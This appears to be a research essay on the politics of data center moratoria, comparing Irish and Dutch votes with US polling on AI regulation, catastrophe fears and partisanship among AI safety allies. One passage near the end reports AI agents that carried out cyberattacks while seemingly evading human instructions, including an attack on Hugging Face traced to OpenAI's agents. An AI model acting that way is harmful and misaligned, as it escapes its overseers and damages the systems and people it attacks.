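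Republicans are more likely to support measures on costs and local control than a national halt. Helhoski reports in *Data Centers Are a Potent, Bipartisan Battleground in the Midterms* that 47 percent of Republicans opposed data center construction in a September New York Times/Siena poll, compared with 75 percent of Democrats. Most Republicans would accept a Republican senator's vote to make data centers pay for their own power, but they may not accept a vote to stop construction nationwide.

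Trump's veto will probably force Republicans in Congress to take a side on data centers. He has promised to veto much of what Democrats pass, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In the 2026 campaign, Republicans could oppose data centers by making promises, and few had to vote against Trump. An override vote would make them choose between the president and their constituents, and it would show where each party stands much more clearly than anything that happened in the campaign.

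## How were data center moratoria in Ireland and the Netherlands seen politically?

Neither country divided over data centers the way Americans have over climate change. In Ireland, left-wing opposition parties wanted a moratorium and a mostly center-right government rejected it. But the Greens voted with the government, and several rural politicians who had opposed a major climate bill voted with the left. In the Netherlands, most parties on both the left and the right wanted to restrict the largest data centers.

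### Ireland: a pause or new rules?

Ireland had about 70 data centers in 2021. Data centers had used about 11 percent of the country's electricity in 2020, and EirGrid, the state-owned national grid operator, expected them and other large users to need 27 percent by the end of the decade. (Ireland's Central Statistics Office put data centers' share at 22 percent for 2024.) The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), had warned of "rolling blackouts". Grid operators had issued seven alerts about tight supply in 15 months, compared with 11 in the previous ten years.

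The 2021 figures come from the Oireachtas' *Data Centre Moratorium* (2021), the record of a parliamentary vote on September 29, 2021. Jennifer Whitmore of the Social Democrats, a small center-left party, had asked the Dáil, the lower house, to call for a moratorium until the government had studied how data centers affected the economy, the environment and the energy supply. In her speech (Oireachtas, 2021), she talked about climate targets, but also about blackouts, household bills and the risk of scaring off employers who create more jobs than data centers do. She pointed out that the Netherlands and Singapore had already stopped issuing permits, and said her party was "not opposed to data centres".

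The government was a coalition of the Greens and two larger center-right parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael. It proposed an amendment that deleted Whitmore's text and left the matter to the regulator. The two sides were closer than their speeches suggested. Both texts pointed toward giving priority to data centers that chose a suitable location, generated some of their own power and could cut their use when supplies ran short. The two sides disagreed about whether to stop building data centers in the meantime.

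Micheál Martin, the prime minister, called a ban "too crude a measure", according to The Journal's *Government to oppose proposal to ban data centres in Ireland* (2021). Eamon Ryan, the Green minister responsible for energy, preferred "policy and regulation", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland should pause development of data centres, Dáil told*. Fine Gael's Fergus O'Dowd called the proposal out of touch and hypocritical in *Banning data centres is head in the clouds stuff from Opposition* (2021). But he also claimed to be defending the climate, arguing that people who do more online drive less, and that they need data centers to do more online.

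The government won by 80 votes to 61. All 12 Greens voted with it, and if they had switched sides it would have lost by 73 to 68.

The vote put the Greens at odds with climate campaigners. In *Ireland sleepwalking into a disaster with data centre growth*, the environmental group Friends of the Earth backed Whitmore's motion and asked for a halt to new connections until the government had done a proper assessment and consulted the public. It said constituents had contacted all 160 members of the Dáil.

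Brian Leddin, the Green Party politician who chaired the parliamentary committee on climate, argued that data centers could buy power from wind farms planned off the west coast. Those wind farms would need customers nearby because the power lines to the east would be full. A supporter of a ban replied that adding demand along with renewable power was like trying to walk down an escalator that is going up. Who was right depended on whether data centers would lead companies to build additional wind farms. If they only took power from wind farms that would have been built anyway, the country would burn more gas.

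### Two votes, a week apart

People Before Profit, a small socialist party, went well beyond a pause with a bill to ban new data centers, terminals for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) and other new fossil fuel infrastructure. The bill had "Climate Emergency Measures" in its title, and its sponsor, Bríd Smith, told the Dáil that the choice was "either data centres or climate action". The Social Democrats, Labour and Sinn Féin (the largest opposition party) all supported her bill in that debate (Oireachtas, 2021), although they had asked only for a pause the day before.

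The industry had organized too. Smith told the Dáil that within a week of her introducing the bill, the business lobby IBEC had set up a group called Cloud Infrastructure Ireland, led by a former Labour member.

On the day of the vote, Smith argued that Ireland should refuse new data centers until the grid could cope, according to Staines (2021), in *Ireland must stop building data centres until the electricty grid can cope*. Her bill, which made a stronger demand, lost by 50 votes to 81 on October 6 (Oireachtas, *Planning and Development (Climate Emergency Measures) (Amendment) Bill 2021*, 2021).

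In May 2021, only twelve members of the Dáil voted against the government's climate bill in its first vote there. Agriland's *Climate bill progresses to committee stage* (2021) lists their names, and most were independents from rural areas. The two votes are worth comparing because if association with environmentalists put anyone off a data center moratorium, it should have been these twelve.

| Vote in 2021 | Result | The 12 opponents of the climate bill |
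|---|---|---|
| Climate bill, May 12 | Passed, 127–12 | All against |
| Government amendment deleting the call for a moratorium, September 29 | Passed, 80–61 | 8 against deleting it, 1 for, 3 not voting |
| People Before Profit's ban, October 6 | Failed, 50–81 | 1 for the ban, 8 against, 3 not voting |

The first result comes from the Oireachtas' *Climate Action and Low Carbon Development (Amendment) Bill 2021* (2021). The last row includes one vote against the ban that appears in a note to the official record but not in its count.

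Eight of the 12 sided with the Social Democrats on the pause, even though Friends of the Earth was campaigning for it. A week later, five of those eight voted against the ban and two did not vote. Only Joan Collins, a left-winger from Dublin who had little in common with the others, supported it.

Rural conservatives may have been willing to accept a temporary halt justified partly by blackouts and bills, but not a ban that came with a list of climate demands. This would fit what happened with carbon dioxide pipelines in the American Midwest, where a narrow demand kept its Republican supporters. But the two Irish proposals differed in several ways. The ban was not temporary, socialists had written it, and it also covered LNG. Two of the five who switched, Danny and Michael Healy-Rae, represented Kerry, where a company wanted to build an LNG terminal, and they may have cared more about the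 terminal than about data centers.

The motion in the first vote would not have forced the government to do anything, so an independent who disliked the government could vote against its amendment without wanting a moratorium very much. Five people are also too few to show how conservatives in general would react.

### A moratorium in all but name

On November 23, 2021, eight weeks after the Dáil rejected a moratorium, the regulator, the CRU, introduced something close to one. A minister later told the Oireachtas (2024) that EirGrid had advised the CRU about network bottlenecks and security of supply. The CRU told the grid companies to judge each application by criteria that included the data center's location, and to offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU maintained that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government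 policy, but the law firm William Fry considers the criteria so onerous that they amounted to one. EirGrid did not expect to connect new data centers around Dublin before about 2028.

This was convenient for almost everyone in the coalition. The CRU answers to a parliamentary committee, not a minister, so data centers could be restricted without Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael voting for it or the Greens breaking with their partners. Supporters of a pause got much of what they had asked for, but no law or vote they could claim as a victory.

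The restrictions lasted four years. The CRU published a draft replacement in February 2025 and the final policy on December 12. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), the criteria for data centers that can draw more than 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) include:

- generating capacity on the site or close to it that operators can turn on when needed;
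- new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the data center's annual demand;
- the location of the connection.

The Irish Times reported in *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) that the data centers will also have to supply power to homes and businesses. In announcing the policy, the CRU praised data centers as "core infrastructure". Ireland went from nearly stopping data centers to allowing them if they supply their own power. That is closer to bipartisan American proposals to make data centers cover their own costs than to the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

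Calls for a real moratorium continued. People Before Profit reintroduced its bill in June 2023, again with "Climate Emergency Measures" in the title, according to the Oireachtas' *Planning and Development (Climate Emergency Measures) (Amendment) Bill 2023* (2023). In September 2025 a councillor in South Dublin proposed asking the climate minister for a national halt, according to South Dublin County Council's *Motion No. 1* (2025).

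### The Netherlands: from Haarlemmermeer to Zeewolde

In 2019 Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, where Schiphol airport is located, paused new data centers. A member of parliament recalled in a committee debate of the Dutch lower house that Haarlemmermeer acted because it was short of power capacity and space (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022). Amsterdam later let building resume, with limits on where data centers could go and how much power they could draw, and has since tightened its policy.

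Dutch national politicians took little interest until Meta planned the country's largest data center outside Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam. The campus would have covered about 160 hectares (400 acres), according to a report by the Rathenau Institute, a technology research body, that the senate published (Eerste Kamer (2022)). Much of the anger was about building on farmland.

In December 2021 the town council voted to rezone the land, with 11 of 19 councillors in favor. NL Times (2022) reported that supporters pointed to jobs and tax revenue. Leefbaar Zeewolde ("Livable Zeewolde"), a purely local party, voted against. It had been asking since March 2021 whether the data center would use green power meant for households and existing businesses (Leefbaar Zeewolde, *Vragen over het datacenter*, 2021). It also doubted that anyone would make proper use of the waste heat.

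In Zeewolde's council election on March 16, 2022, Leefbaar Zeewolde doubled its seats to 10, enough to govern alone, which is rare in the Netherlands. NL Times' *Facebook data center dealt a blow with Zeewolde election results* (2022) reported that Tom Zonneveld, the party's leader, credited its opposition to Meta for the win. He wanted to stop the data center but admitted to the broadcaster NOS that the rezoning would be hard to reverse, according to DutchNews' *Town council says no* (2022). Within two weeks of the election, Meta halted its plans, saying it wanted to be "a good neighbor" and needed local support.

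The national government acted before the local revolt, so the revolt didn't force it to act. Under the coalition agreement, ministers already had to tighten the rules for hyperscale data centers. On February 16, a month before the election, Hugo de Jonge, the minister for housing and planning, announced a temporary halt to permits for them nearly everywhere in the country. The halt didn't cover Zeewolde, so the local vote still mattered.

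In June he followed it with a draft decree that would make the ban permanent. Every municipality except two would have to prohibit data centers that both occupied at least 10 hectares (25 acres) and drew at least 70 megawatts. The exceptions were Hollands Kroon, which already had hyperscale data centers, and Het Hogeland, on the northern coast. Both are near places where power from offshore wind farms comes ashore.

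The Dutch limit was much narrower than the American bill, which would cover many sites that draw just over 20 megawatts. A data center on 9 hectares would be exempt from the Dutch limit however much power it used. D66, a liberal party in the government, complained about this and asked De Jonge to ban sites that passed either the land or the power threshold. He refused because he wanted the rule to apply only to hyperscale sites.

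### Where the Dutch parties stood

Eight members of parliament spoke for nine parties in the committee debate on June 23, 2022. The table gives their positions on hyperscale data centers.

| Party | Political position | View of hyperscale data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Party for the Animals | Green left, opposition | No place for them, and no exempt municipalities |
| GroenLinks | Green left, opposition | National control, and doubts about both exemptions |
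| SP | Socialist, opposition | Questioned whether the country needed more |
| D66 | Liberal, governing | Welcomed the limits and wanted them stricter |
| ChristenUnie | Christian, governing | No need, no public support and no room |
| VVD | Center-right, governing | Welcomed the limits and wanted conditions in the exempt areas |
| JA21, also speaking for BBB | Right-wing party and farmers' party, opposition | Against them, but in favor of ordinary data centers |
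| PVV | Far right, opposition | Open to controlled growth |

De Jonge belonged to the Christian Democrats, the fourth governing party, so the whole coalition supported the limits. The VVD, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party, is usually friendly to business. Its speaker still wanted the state to attract foreign companies, but she said that Zeewolde had been a wake-up call for everybody and that nobody had properly studied what hyperscale data centers did for the Dutch economy. GroenLinks found the VVD's enthusiasm for government control "refreshing".

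The Dutch party JA21 made a right-wing case against hyperscale data centers. Its speaker called them "takers" that provide hardly any local jobs, clog the grid and bring countless wind turbines that residents have to live with. A party that dislikes wind farms could therefore oppose the same data centers as a party that wants more green power for households.

Concern about farmland made even less likely allies of BBB, the farmers' party, and the Party for the Animals, which wanted to shrink the country's herds. Both opposed hyperscale data centers, and the Party for the Animals listed the loss of fertile farmland among its reasons. The debate took place during a bitter conflict over nitrogen pollution from livestock, and there had been large demonstrations the day before. The PVV's speaker, Van Weerdenburg, accused the Party for the Animals of hypocrisy and asked whether it would turn the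 Zeewolde site back into agricultural land. The party said yes and offered to support her if she proposed it.

The PVV was a mild exception among the parties. Van Weerdenburg doubted that the country could fit many more hyperscale sites and said her party preferred a green meadow with cows in it. But she worried about how foreign investors would see the government's treatment of Meta. She also blamed climate policy for the power shortage, which she said the "green church" had created by insisting on renewable energy. This was the closest the Dutch debate came to the reaction that skeptics of an alliance fear in America, and no other party on the right joined in.

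### Power shortages compared with farmland

A power shortage is a technical problem, and the Irish government left it to the regulator. The regulator had to decide only whether the grid could carry data centers, not whether they were good for the country. This kept most of the dispute out of elections. It also meant that companies could end the restrictions by solving the problem, and the 2025 policy sets out how they can do this.

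In Zeewolde, a famous foreign company wanted to build a data center on local farmland. Installing a gas turbine couldn't resolve a dispute over land use, and voters could reject the project in an election, so opposition produced a quick, clear result. But because the dispute was about location, the national rule that followed still allowed hyperscale data centers in two municipalities and smaller ones everywhere.

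The Irish government defended data centers by pointing out that the foreign companies running them supported more than 20,000 direct jobs. Dutch politicians had less to lose, and some resented how Meta had arrived. Renske Leijten of the SP said that officials had worked on the plan out of public view since 2017 under the code name Project Tulip. In an answer to parliament, De Jonge (2022) said that the state's investment agency had not recruited Meta and that the company had made the first approach, in March 2019. The association of Dutch municipalities also rejected the blame, writing to parliament in April that municipalities "do not bring in data centers" (VNG (2022)).

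The contrast is only partial, because the Dutch grid was also full. D66 said that even schools in Amsterdam couldn't get connections, and Leefbaar Zeewolde had objected to Meta's use of electricity from the start. The farmland and Meta's involvement probably explain why Zeewolde became famous, while the lack of grid capacity helps explain why parties that generally liked data centers agreed to restrict the biggest ones.

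### Did data centers become a left-right issue?

In Ireland, views on a data center moratorium split partly along left-right lines. The opposition parties on the left all supported one, and the two center-right parties opposed it. But the Greens' position suggests that being in government mattered as much as ideology. They shared the campaigners' goals, but they also had ministers and a coalition to protect. One supporter of the moratorium told them that they would have voted for it in opposition, and he was probably right.

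Data centers hardly became a left-right issue in the Netherlands. The governing parties of the center and right restricted hyperscale sites themselves, so the left needed to campaign only for fewer exceptions, rather than for a halt.

Having many parties made it easier in both countries to take a position on data centers without being identified with everyone else who held it. Rural independents in Ireland could vote with the Social Democrats one week and against People Before Profit the next without being mistaken for socialists. JA21 could oppose Meta's campus without aligning itself with the Party for the Animals. This is harder for an American Republican who supports a moratorium, because there is only one other major party to be associated with. American governments are also seldom coalitions in which a green party has to defend a center-right energy policy.

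The larger difference is that environmentalism hurt politicians less in Ireland than it does in the United States. The Dáil had backed the climate bill by 127 votes to 12, and both sides of the moratorium debate claimed to be protecting the climate. Leddin attacked the opposition's proposals as populism but agreed with its members that the country faced "an existential crisis". Climate change divides the American parties much more deeply. If a climate label did lose People Before Profit's bill the votes of rural independents, the same label would probably do more damage among Republicans. The Irish and Dutch cases therefore give more hope for halts justified by grid capacity, electricity bills or farmland than for halts presented as climate policy.

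Roll calls and speeches in Ireland and the Netherlands show where parties stood, but not whether conservative voters came to see opposition to data centers as a left-wing cause.

Most of the political dispute took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI risk played no part in it. The closest anyone came to objecting to the technology itself was when a supporter of People Before Profit's bill asked how much data center activity is useful and how much is advertising and surveillance. No Irish or Dutch politician had to decide whether to support a pause on data centers alongside people warning about human extinction, so we can't tell whether the coalitions would have held together with them involved.

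## Is concern about AI risk itself becoming partisan?

Democrats now worry about AI somewhat more than Republicans do, and they are roughly 20 points more likely to want more government regulation of it. But most Republicans also want more regulation, and the gap on regulation existed before Sanders introduced his data center bill in March 2026.

Polls about "concern" can measure different opinions. Someone can dislike AI in daily life without expecting a catastrophe. Someone else can believe AI might destroy humanity and still oppose a law to slow it down, because China might not slow down too.

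### General worry about AI

Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, but the two parties are now about equally worried. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew surveys in which about 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2023. By June 2025, the shares were 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats.

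That swing, from 13 points more concern among Republicans to 1 point more among Democrats, took about two years. If it had continued at the same rate, Democrats would have been about 10 points more concerned than Republicans by October 2026, even without the campaign against data centers. A gap of that size today would therefore be poor evidence that the campaign had made AI partisan.

Pew's overall figure has barely changed since. In June 2026, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited (SSRS, 2026), up from 50 percent a year earlier.

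Other polls from 2026 differ widely on the size of the party gap. In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" because 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats saw it as at least somewhat risky for society. But those figures combine people who have mild doubts with people who are terrified, so they could hide a large difference in how strongly each party feels.

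An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October found a wider gap. Sixty-three percent of Democrats said AI was bad for society, compared with 47 percent of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fifty-one percent of Republicans said it was good.

The largest apparent change is in opinion about the speed of AI development. At the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that the shares were 76 and 54 percent in a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC. The gap was 5 points in the first poll and 22 in the second.

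Some of that increase may come from the change of pollster. YouGov found a gap of only 12 points on local data centers, smaller than in most other polls, so its surveys may show less division between the parties. But a 17-point difference is hard to dismiss entirely, and it would be useful for the same pollster to repeat either question.

### Fear of catastrophe

How many Americans fear a catastrophe depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. These are the results of four questions from 2026:

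- Sixty-three percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, in a September Politico poll described by Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
- Sixty-two percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.
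- Thirty-three percent said there was a high risk of human extinction, in the ABC poll.
- Twenty-two percent agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, according to YouGov.

Most people, then, think a catastrophe is possible, but far fewer think it is likely.

The ABC poll is the best recent source on party differences. In it, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans said the risk of extinction was high. This 16-point gap is smaller than the poll's 23-point gap on local data centers, but it is larger in relative terms. Democrats were about 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, and 1.4 times as likely to oppose a local data center.

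Earlier in 2026, YouGov found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That 9-point gap doesn't show whether the gap on AI has grown, because "a technology" would also include nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

The parties agree much more about keeping AI under human control. About 8 in 10 adults want the government to make this a high priority, and Labow reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. This is encouraging for AI safety advocates, but human control is easy to support when a poll doesn't mention the tradeoffs.

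### Support for regulation

In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country. Although the question was about trust, readers could easily take Anderson and Bishop's headline, that views on regulation "differ", to mean that Republicans opposed regulation.

Polls that ask whether people want more regulation show a gap in the opposite direction. The next table compares this gap with the one on data centers in the same polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives detailed results for both of Annenberg's surveys. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. Annenberg and ABC asked whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI, while the other two asked whether people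 wanted more or stricter regulation.

| Poll | Want more AI regulation (Democrats / Republicans) | Party gap (points) | Against data centers (Democrats / Republicans) | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar | 77% / 53% | 24 | 57% / 39%, local | 18 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun–Jul | 80% / 58% | 22 | 69% / 54%, local | 15 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, early October, from CNA | 80% / 61% | 19 | 69% / 43%, want limits on building | 26 |
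| ABC, October 9–13, from The Pulse of NH | 80% / 54% | 26 | 81% / 58%, local | 23 |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 7–15 | 82% / 61% | 21 | 79% / 47%, any more construction | 32 |

The two subjects divide the parties about equally, with an average gap of about 22 points on AI regulation and 23 on data centers. But Republican support for more AI regulation looks more dependable than Republican opposition to data centers, because most Republicans wanted more regulation in all five surveys, while a majority took a position against data centers in only two.

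Support for particular measures is harder to compare. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, described strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. People often like such measures before they have heard arguments against them.

Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to do so, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. But 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. A Republican voter may therefore support strict American rules but reject the international treaty against superintelligence that some AI safety advocates want.

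### Did data centers widen the gap?

Annenberg's two surveys are the best available test of whether partisanship over data centers has spread to AI, because one came before Sanders introduced his bill and the other came after. The first ended on March 20, five days before the bill was introduced. The second ran from June 16 to July 19, with the same questions and mostly the same people. If the bill had made AI regulation look like a left-wing cause, Republican support for regulation should have fallen or the party gap should have grown.

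Neither happened. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53 to 58 percent, and the party gap narrowed slightly:

(80 − 58) − (77 − 53) = −2 points

The gap on whether AI would have a negative impact on the country also narrowed, from 7 points to 5. Over the same months, Republican opposition to local data centers rose by 15 points, while Republicans became no less willing to regulate AI.

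The test could have missed a widening of several points in the gap. The margin of error on the change in the gap is roughly 10 points if we treat the surveys as separate samples, and somewhat less because most people answered both. Neither question asked about catastrophe. Many people probably hadn't heard of Sanders's bill by July, and most of the campaign ads about data centers had yet to run.

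The October polls cover part of that later period. ABC found a 26-point gap on regulation, close to the 22 points Annenberg found in the summer, so there is little sign that the campaign divided people on it. Opinion about the pace of AI may have become more partisan, but if data centers were the main reason, we would expect the gap on regulation to have grown too.

Data centers also probably did not create the gap. In July 2024, 75 percent of voters in each party preferred a careful approach to AI over moving as fast as possible, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). By December 2025, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favor a careful approach in a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), although majorities of both still did. Sanders did not endorse a moratorium until that month. The 2024 question may have exaggerated the agreement, since it described the careful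 approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people in either party would oppose.

### What else could divide the parties?

One possible cause of the partisan gap is that a Republican is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal from before. A Democrat who says the government is doing too little may partly mean that Trump is doing too little. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, whereas a gap caused by distrust of left-wing allies would probably last.

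Trump's position could also discourage Republicans from worrying about AI risk. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", a word he has long used about climate change. On September 29, he announced a voluntary accord under which six leading companies would police themselves. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, but CNA notes that the accord includes no stated consequences for companies that don't comply.

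In the ABC poll, 80 percent of MAGA Republicans approved of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 49 percent of non-MAGA Republicans. This doesn't prove that he changed anyone's views of AI, because people who call themselves MAGA probably approve of most things he does. But many Republicans are not following him on AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration hadn't taken AI risks seriously enough or at all.

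The accord can't explain the 22-point gap on the speed of AI, because the interviews for that poll ended the day before the signing. Trump's older argument, that slowing down would let China win, could explain it. According to Goddard, Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries, and respondents as a whole were split on whether to risk falling behind to make AI safer. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China. A Republican could find this argument convincing without any opinion about Sanders or data centers.

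Industry money is a weaker explanation for a gap among voters. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Elon Musk spent at least $474 million on the midterms, but that total covers his spending on every issue. Leading the Future, a political group that investors and AI executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, set up separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. Spending on both parties could make politicians in both more cautious about regulation, but it would not obviously push their voters apart. The spending may not have worked very well either, since Nazzaro and Frazin describe voters as rejecting candidates backed by the industry.

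Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had carried out cyberattacks, seemingly evading human instructions. Annenberg finished its interviews before OpenAI traced July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own agents, but the later polls could reflect these incidents. In the ABC poll, 73 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems.

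If Democrats reacted to the incidents more strongly than Republicans, the gap would have grown, but the incidents should not have made Republicans *less* worried. If Republican concern about the speed of AI really fell from 66 to 54 percent, something else must have caused the drop, such as Trump, China or a reaction against the left. The share of all voters who fear that AI could get out of control was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. That could mean the incidents changed few minds, or that rising fear among Democrats canceled out falling fear among Republicans.

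A pollster could separate some of these causes by asking Republicans whether they know about Sanders's bill and whether they like Trump. If Republicans are reacting against the left, worry should have fallen most among those who know about the bill. If they are following Trump, it should have fallen most among those who like him, whether or not they know about the bill.

### Attacks by association

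Critics are already trying to make AI safety look like part of the left. The Dossier describes the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill as the visible part of a campaign by "Effective Altruist (EA)-aligned advocacy shops". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many people who work on AI safety belong to it. The article also claims that many of the same activist groups spent the last decade promoting "the climate narrative" before turning to data centers. This is almost exactly the association that skeptics of an alliance fear.

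The article mainly objects, though, to the bill's requirement that AI products get federal approval before release, which it compares to censorship. A conservative could object to that requirement regardless of who else supported it. The article also attacks a Capitol event on existential risk that Sanders organized, because two of the four panelists held senior positions in China's AI policy apparatus. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was on the same panel. An AI safety group that stayed out of the data center debate but appeared with Sanders could therefore face much the same attack.

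One reader's comment under the article shows how the attack could work. The reader had objections to AI but was now "rethinking" them, and would rather jump into a volcano than be on the same side as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. We would expect this reaction from Nicholson's experiment on endorsements, but we can't tell from one comment how common it is.

Some elected Republicans were suspicious of AI safety groups well before data centers became a national issue. In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote to the attorney general about whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, should have registered as a foreign agent. Trump's "hoax" remark also doesn't depend on any link between AI safety groups and environmentalists. These groups could stay out of the data center debate entirely and still face hostility from both men.

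Other elected Republicans seem unafraid of the association. Hawley called for a national data center moratorium eight months after Sanders, a famous left-wing senator, introduced his bill for one. The debate over the next bill to require safety testing should show more clearly whether the attack has spread from websites to Congress. It will have spread if Republicans who oppose the bill talk about Sanders, climate activists or the moratorium. If they talk about China and the cost to American companies instead, the attack probably won't have mattered much.

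### The conservative side of AI safety

Some conservative organizations and politicians work on AI safety, and most took it up independently of the environmental movement. Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, the most populist of the organizations. Its other best-known figure, Joe Allen, covered transhumanism for Steve Bannon's program *War Room*. The Dossier claims that AI "doomers" fund the group and that it only pretends to be right-wing, which is hard to believe given Kremer's and Allen's careers.

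The Alliance for Secure AI is closer to the Republican establishment, since its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, used to run Republican campaigns. He links AI to data centers, telling Nazzaro and Frazin after the election that data centers stand for voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. He also attacked corruption, which lets him criticize the industry without mentioning the climate.

In Congress, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced AI systems through a federal testing program before release. Sanders's bill includes a similar condition, but Hawley proposed his six months earlier and without a halt to construction. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort in July 2025 to remove a provision that would have blocked state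 AI laws, and the Senate voted with her 99 to 1. Many of those senators were defending their states' powers or child protection laws, so the vote is weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than Hawley's bill is.

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much they have in common with these conservatives. Many on the right worry mainly about jobs, children, religious faith and Silicon Valley's power over the country. Skeptics point out that few of these concerns have much to do with losing control of advanced AI, and doubt that nationalists would accept a treaty with China. Fox's result on international coordination gives that doubt some support. Some skeptics also expect conservative allies to drop the cause if Trump tells them to. Supporters of an alliance reply that allies don't need to agree about everything, and that someone who wants companies to stop building superintelligence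 is useful whatever their reasons.

### Are politicians or voters more divided?

In August 2026, members of the AI safety community disagreed about whether politicians or voters were more divided by party. One thought that politicians had polarized but their voters had not, and concluded that advocates should stop appealing to the left and concentrate on Republican politicians. Another thought that voters had polarized more than politicians. Republican attorneys general, a Democratic congressman and the sponsors of a bipartisan bill had all responded to the Hugging Face attack, while polls showed Democratic voters 10 to 20 points more opposed to data centers than Republican voters.

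Republican and Democratic voters differ by about 20 points on AI regulation, but most voters in both parties want more of it. Politicians are harder to summarize by party because Trump and Hawley are both Republicans and want nearly opposite things. The president has far more power than a senator, so Republican policy can go against AI regulation even while many Republican politicians and voters support it.

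Voters also haven't settled on which party to trust on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. The September AP-NORC poll had Democrats ahead by 23 percent to 21, with 39 percent trusting neither party. ABC's April poll found a rough tie, but its October poll had Democrats ahead by 26 percent to 19, with about half still trusting neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described the Democratic advantage in September as significant. The public may be starting to see AI as a Democratic issue, although the large share who trust neither party suggests that this shift is far from complete.

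The second participant in the August discussion also distinguished between regulating AI and shutting down its development. Regulation has support in both parties. A shutdown appeals to left-wing populists like Sanders and right-wing populists like Bannon, but the participant argued that Sanders's side is gaining power among Democrats while Bannon's side has lost power among Republicans. If so, a pause on AI could become a partisan demand even if safety testing does not.

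Republican voters may be more open to a pause than their leaders. About two in five people in the Republican-leaning group from the 2024 election experiment supported a temporary stop to powerful AI. That was before Trump returned to office and Sanders took up the cause, so some of them may have changed their minds since.

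## Should AI safety groups join, keep their distance or choose their partners?

AI safety groups would probably do better to choose partners for one purpose at a time than to join the whole campaign against data centers or avoid everyone in it. Much of the disagreement about joining is over whether a moratorium would slow AI and whether AI safety groups could influence a movement so much larger than their own, questions that have little to do with Republicans.

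The fear about partisanship is that Republicans will see opposition to data centers as left-wing and people will come to think of AI safety as part of that opposition. Republicans who were open to AI safety would then turn away, and laws that need votes from both parties would fail.

### Masley's case for keeping away

Andy Masley's main objections would apply even if the two parties agreed completely about data centers. He thinks most opponents care about data centers rather than AI risk, and the open-ended poll answers largely support this. He also thinks most bans would barely slow AI down. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. If that were the average across states and the delays added up, one-year bans in all 50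 states would delay AI progress by about 10 to 21 days.

Masley also argues that bans mostly affect data centers that aren't used to train the most advanced models. Companies train those models at a few campuses, and he knew of no ban that had stopped any of these sites. A shortage of other data centers would make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while training continued, so voters would have less experience of what the newest models can do.

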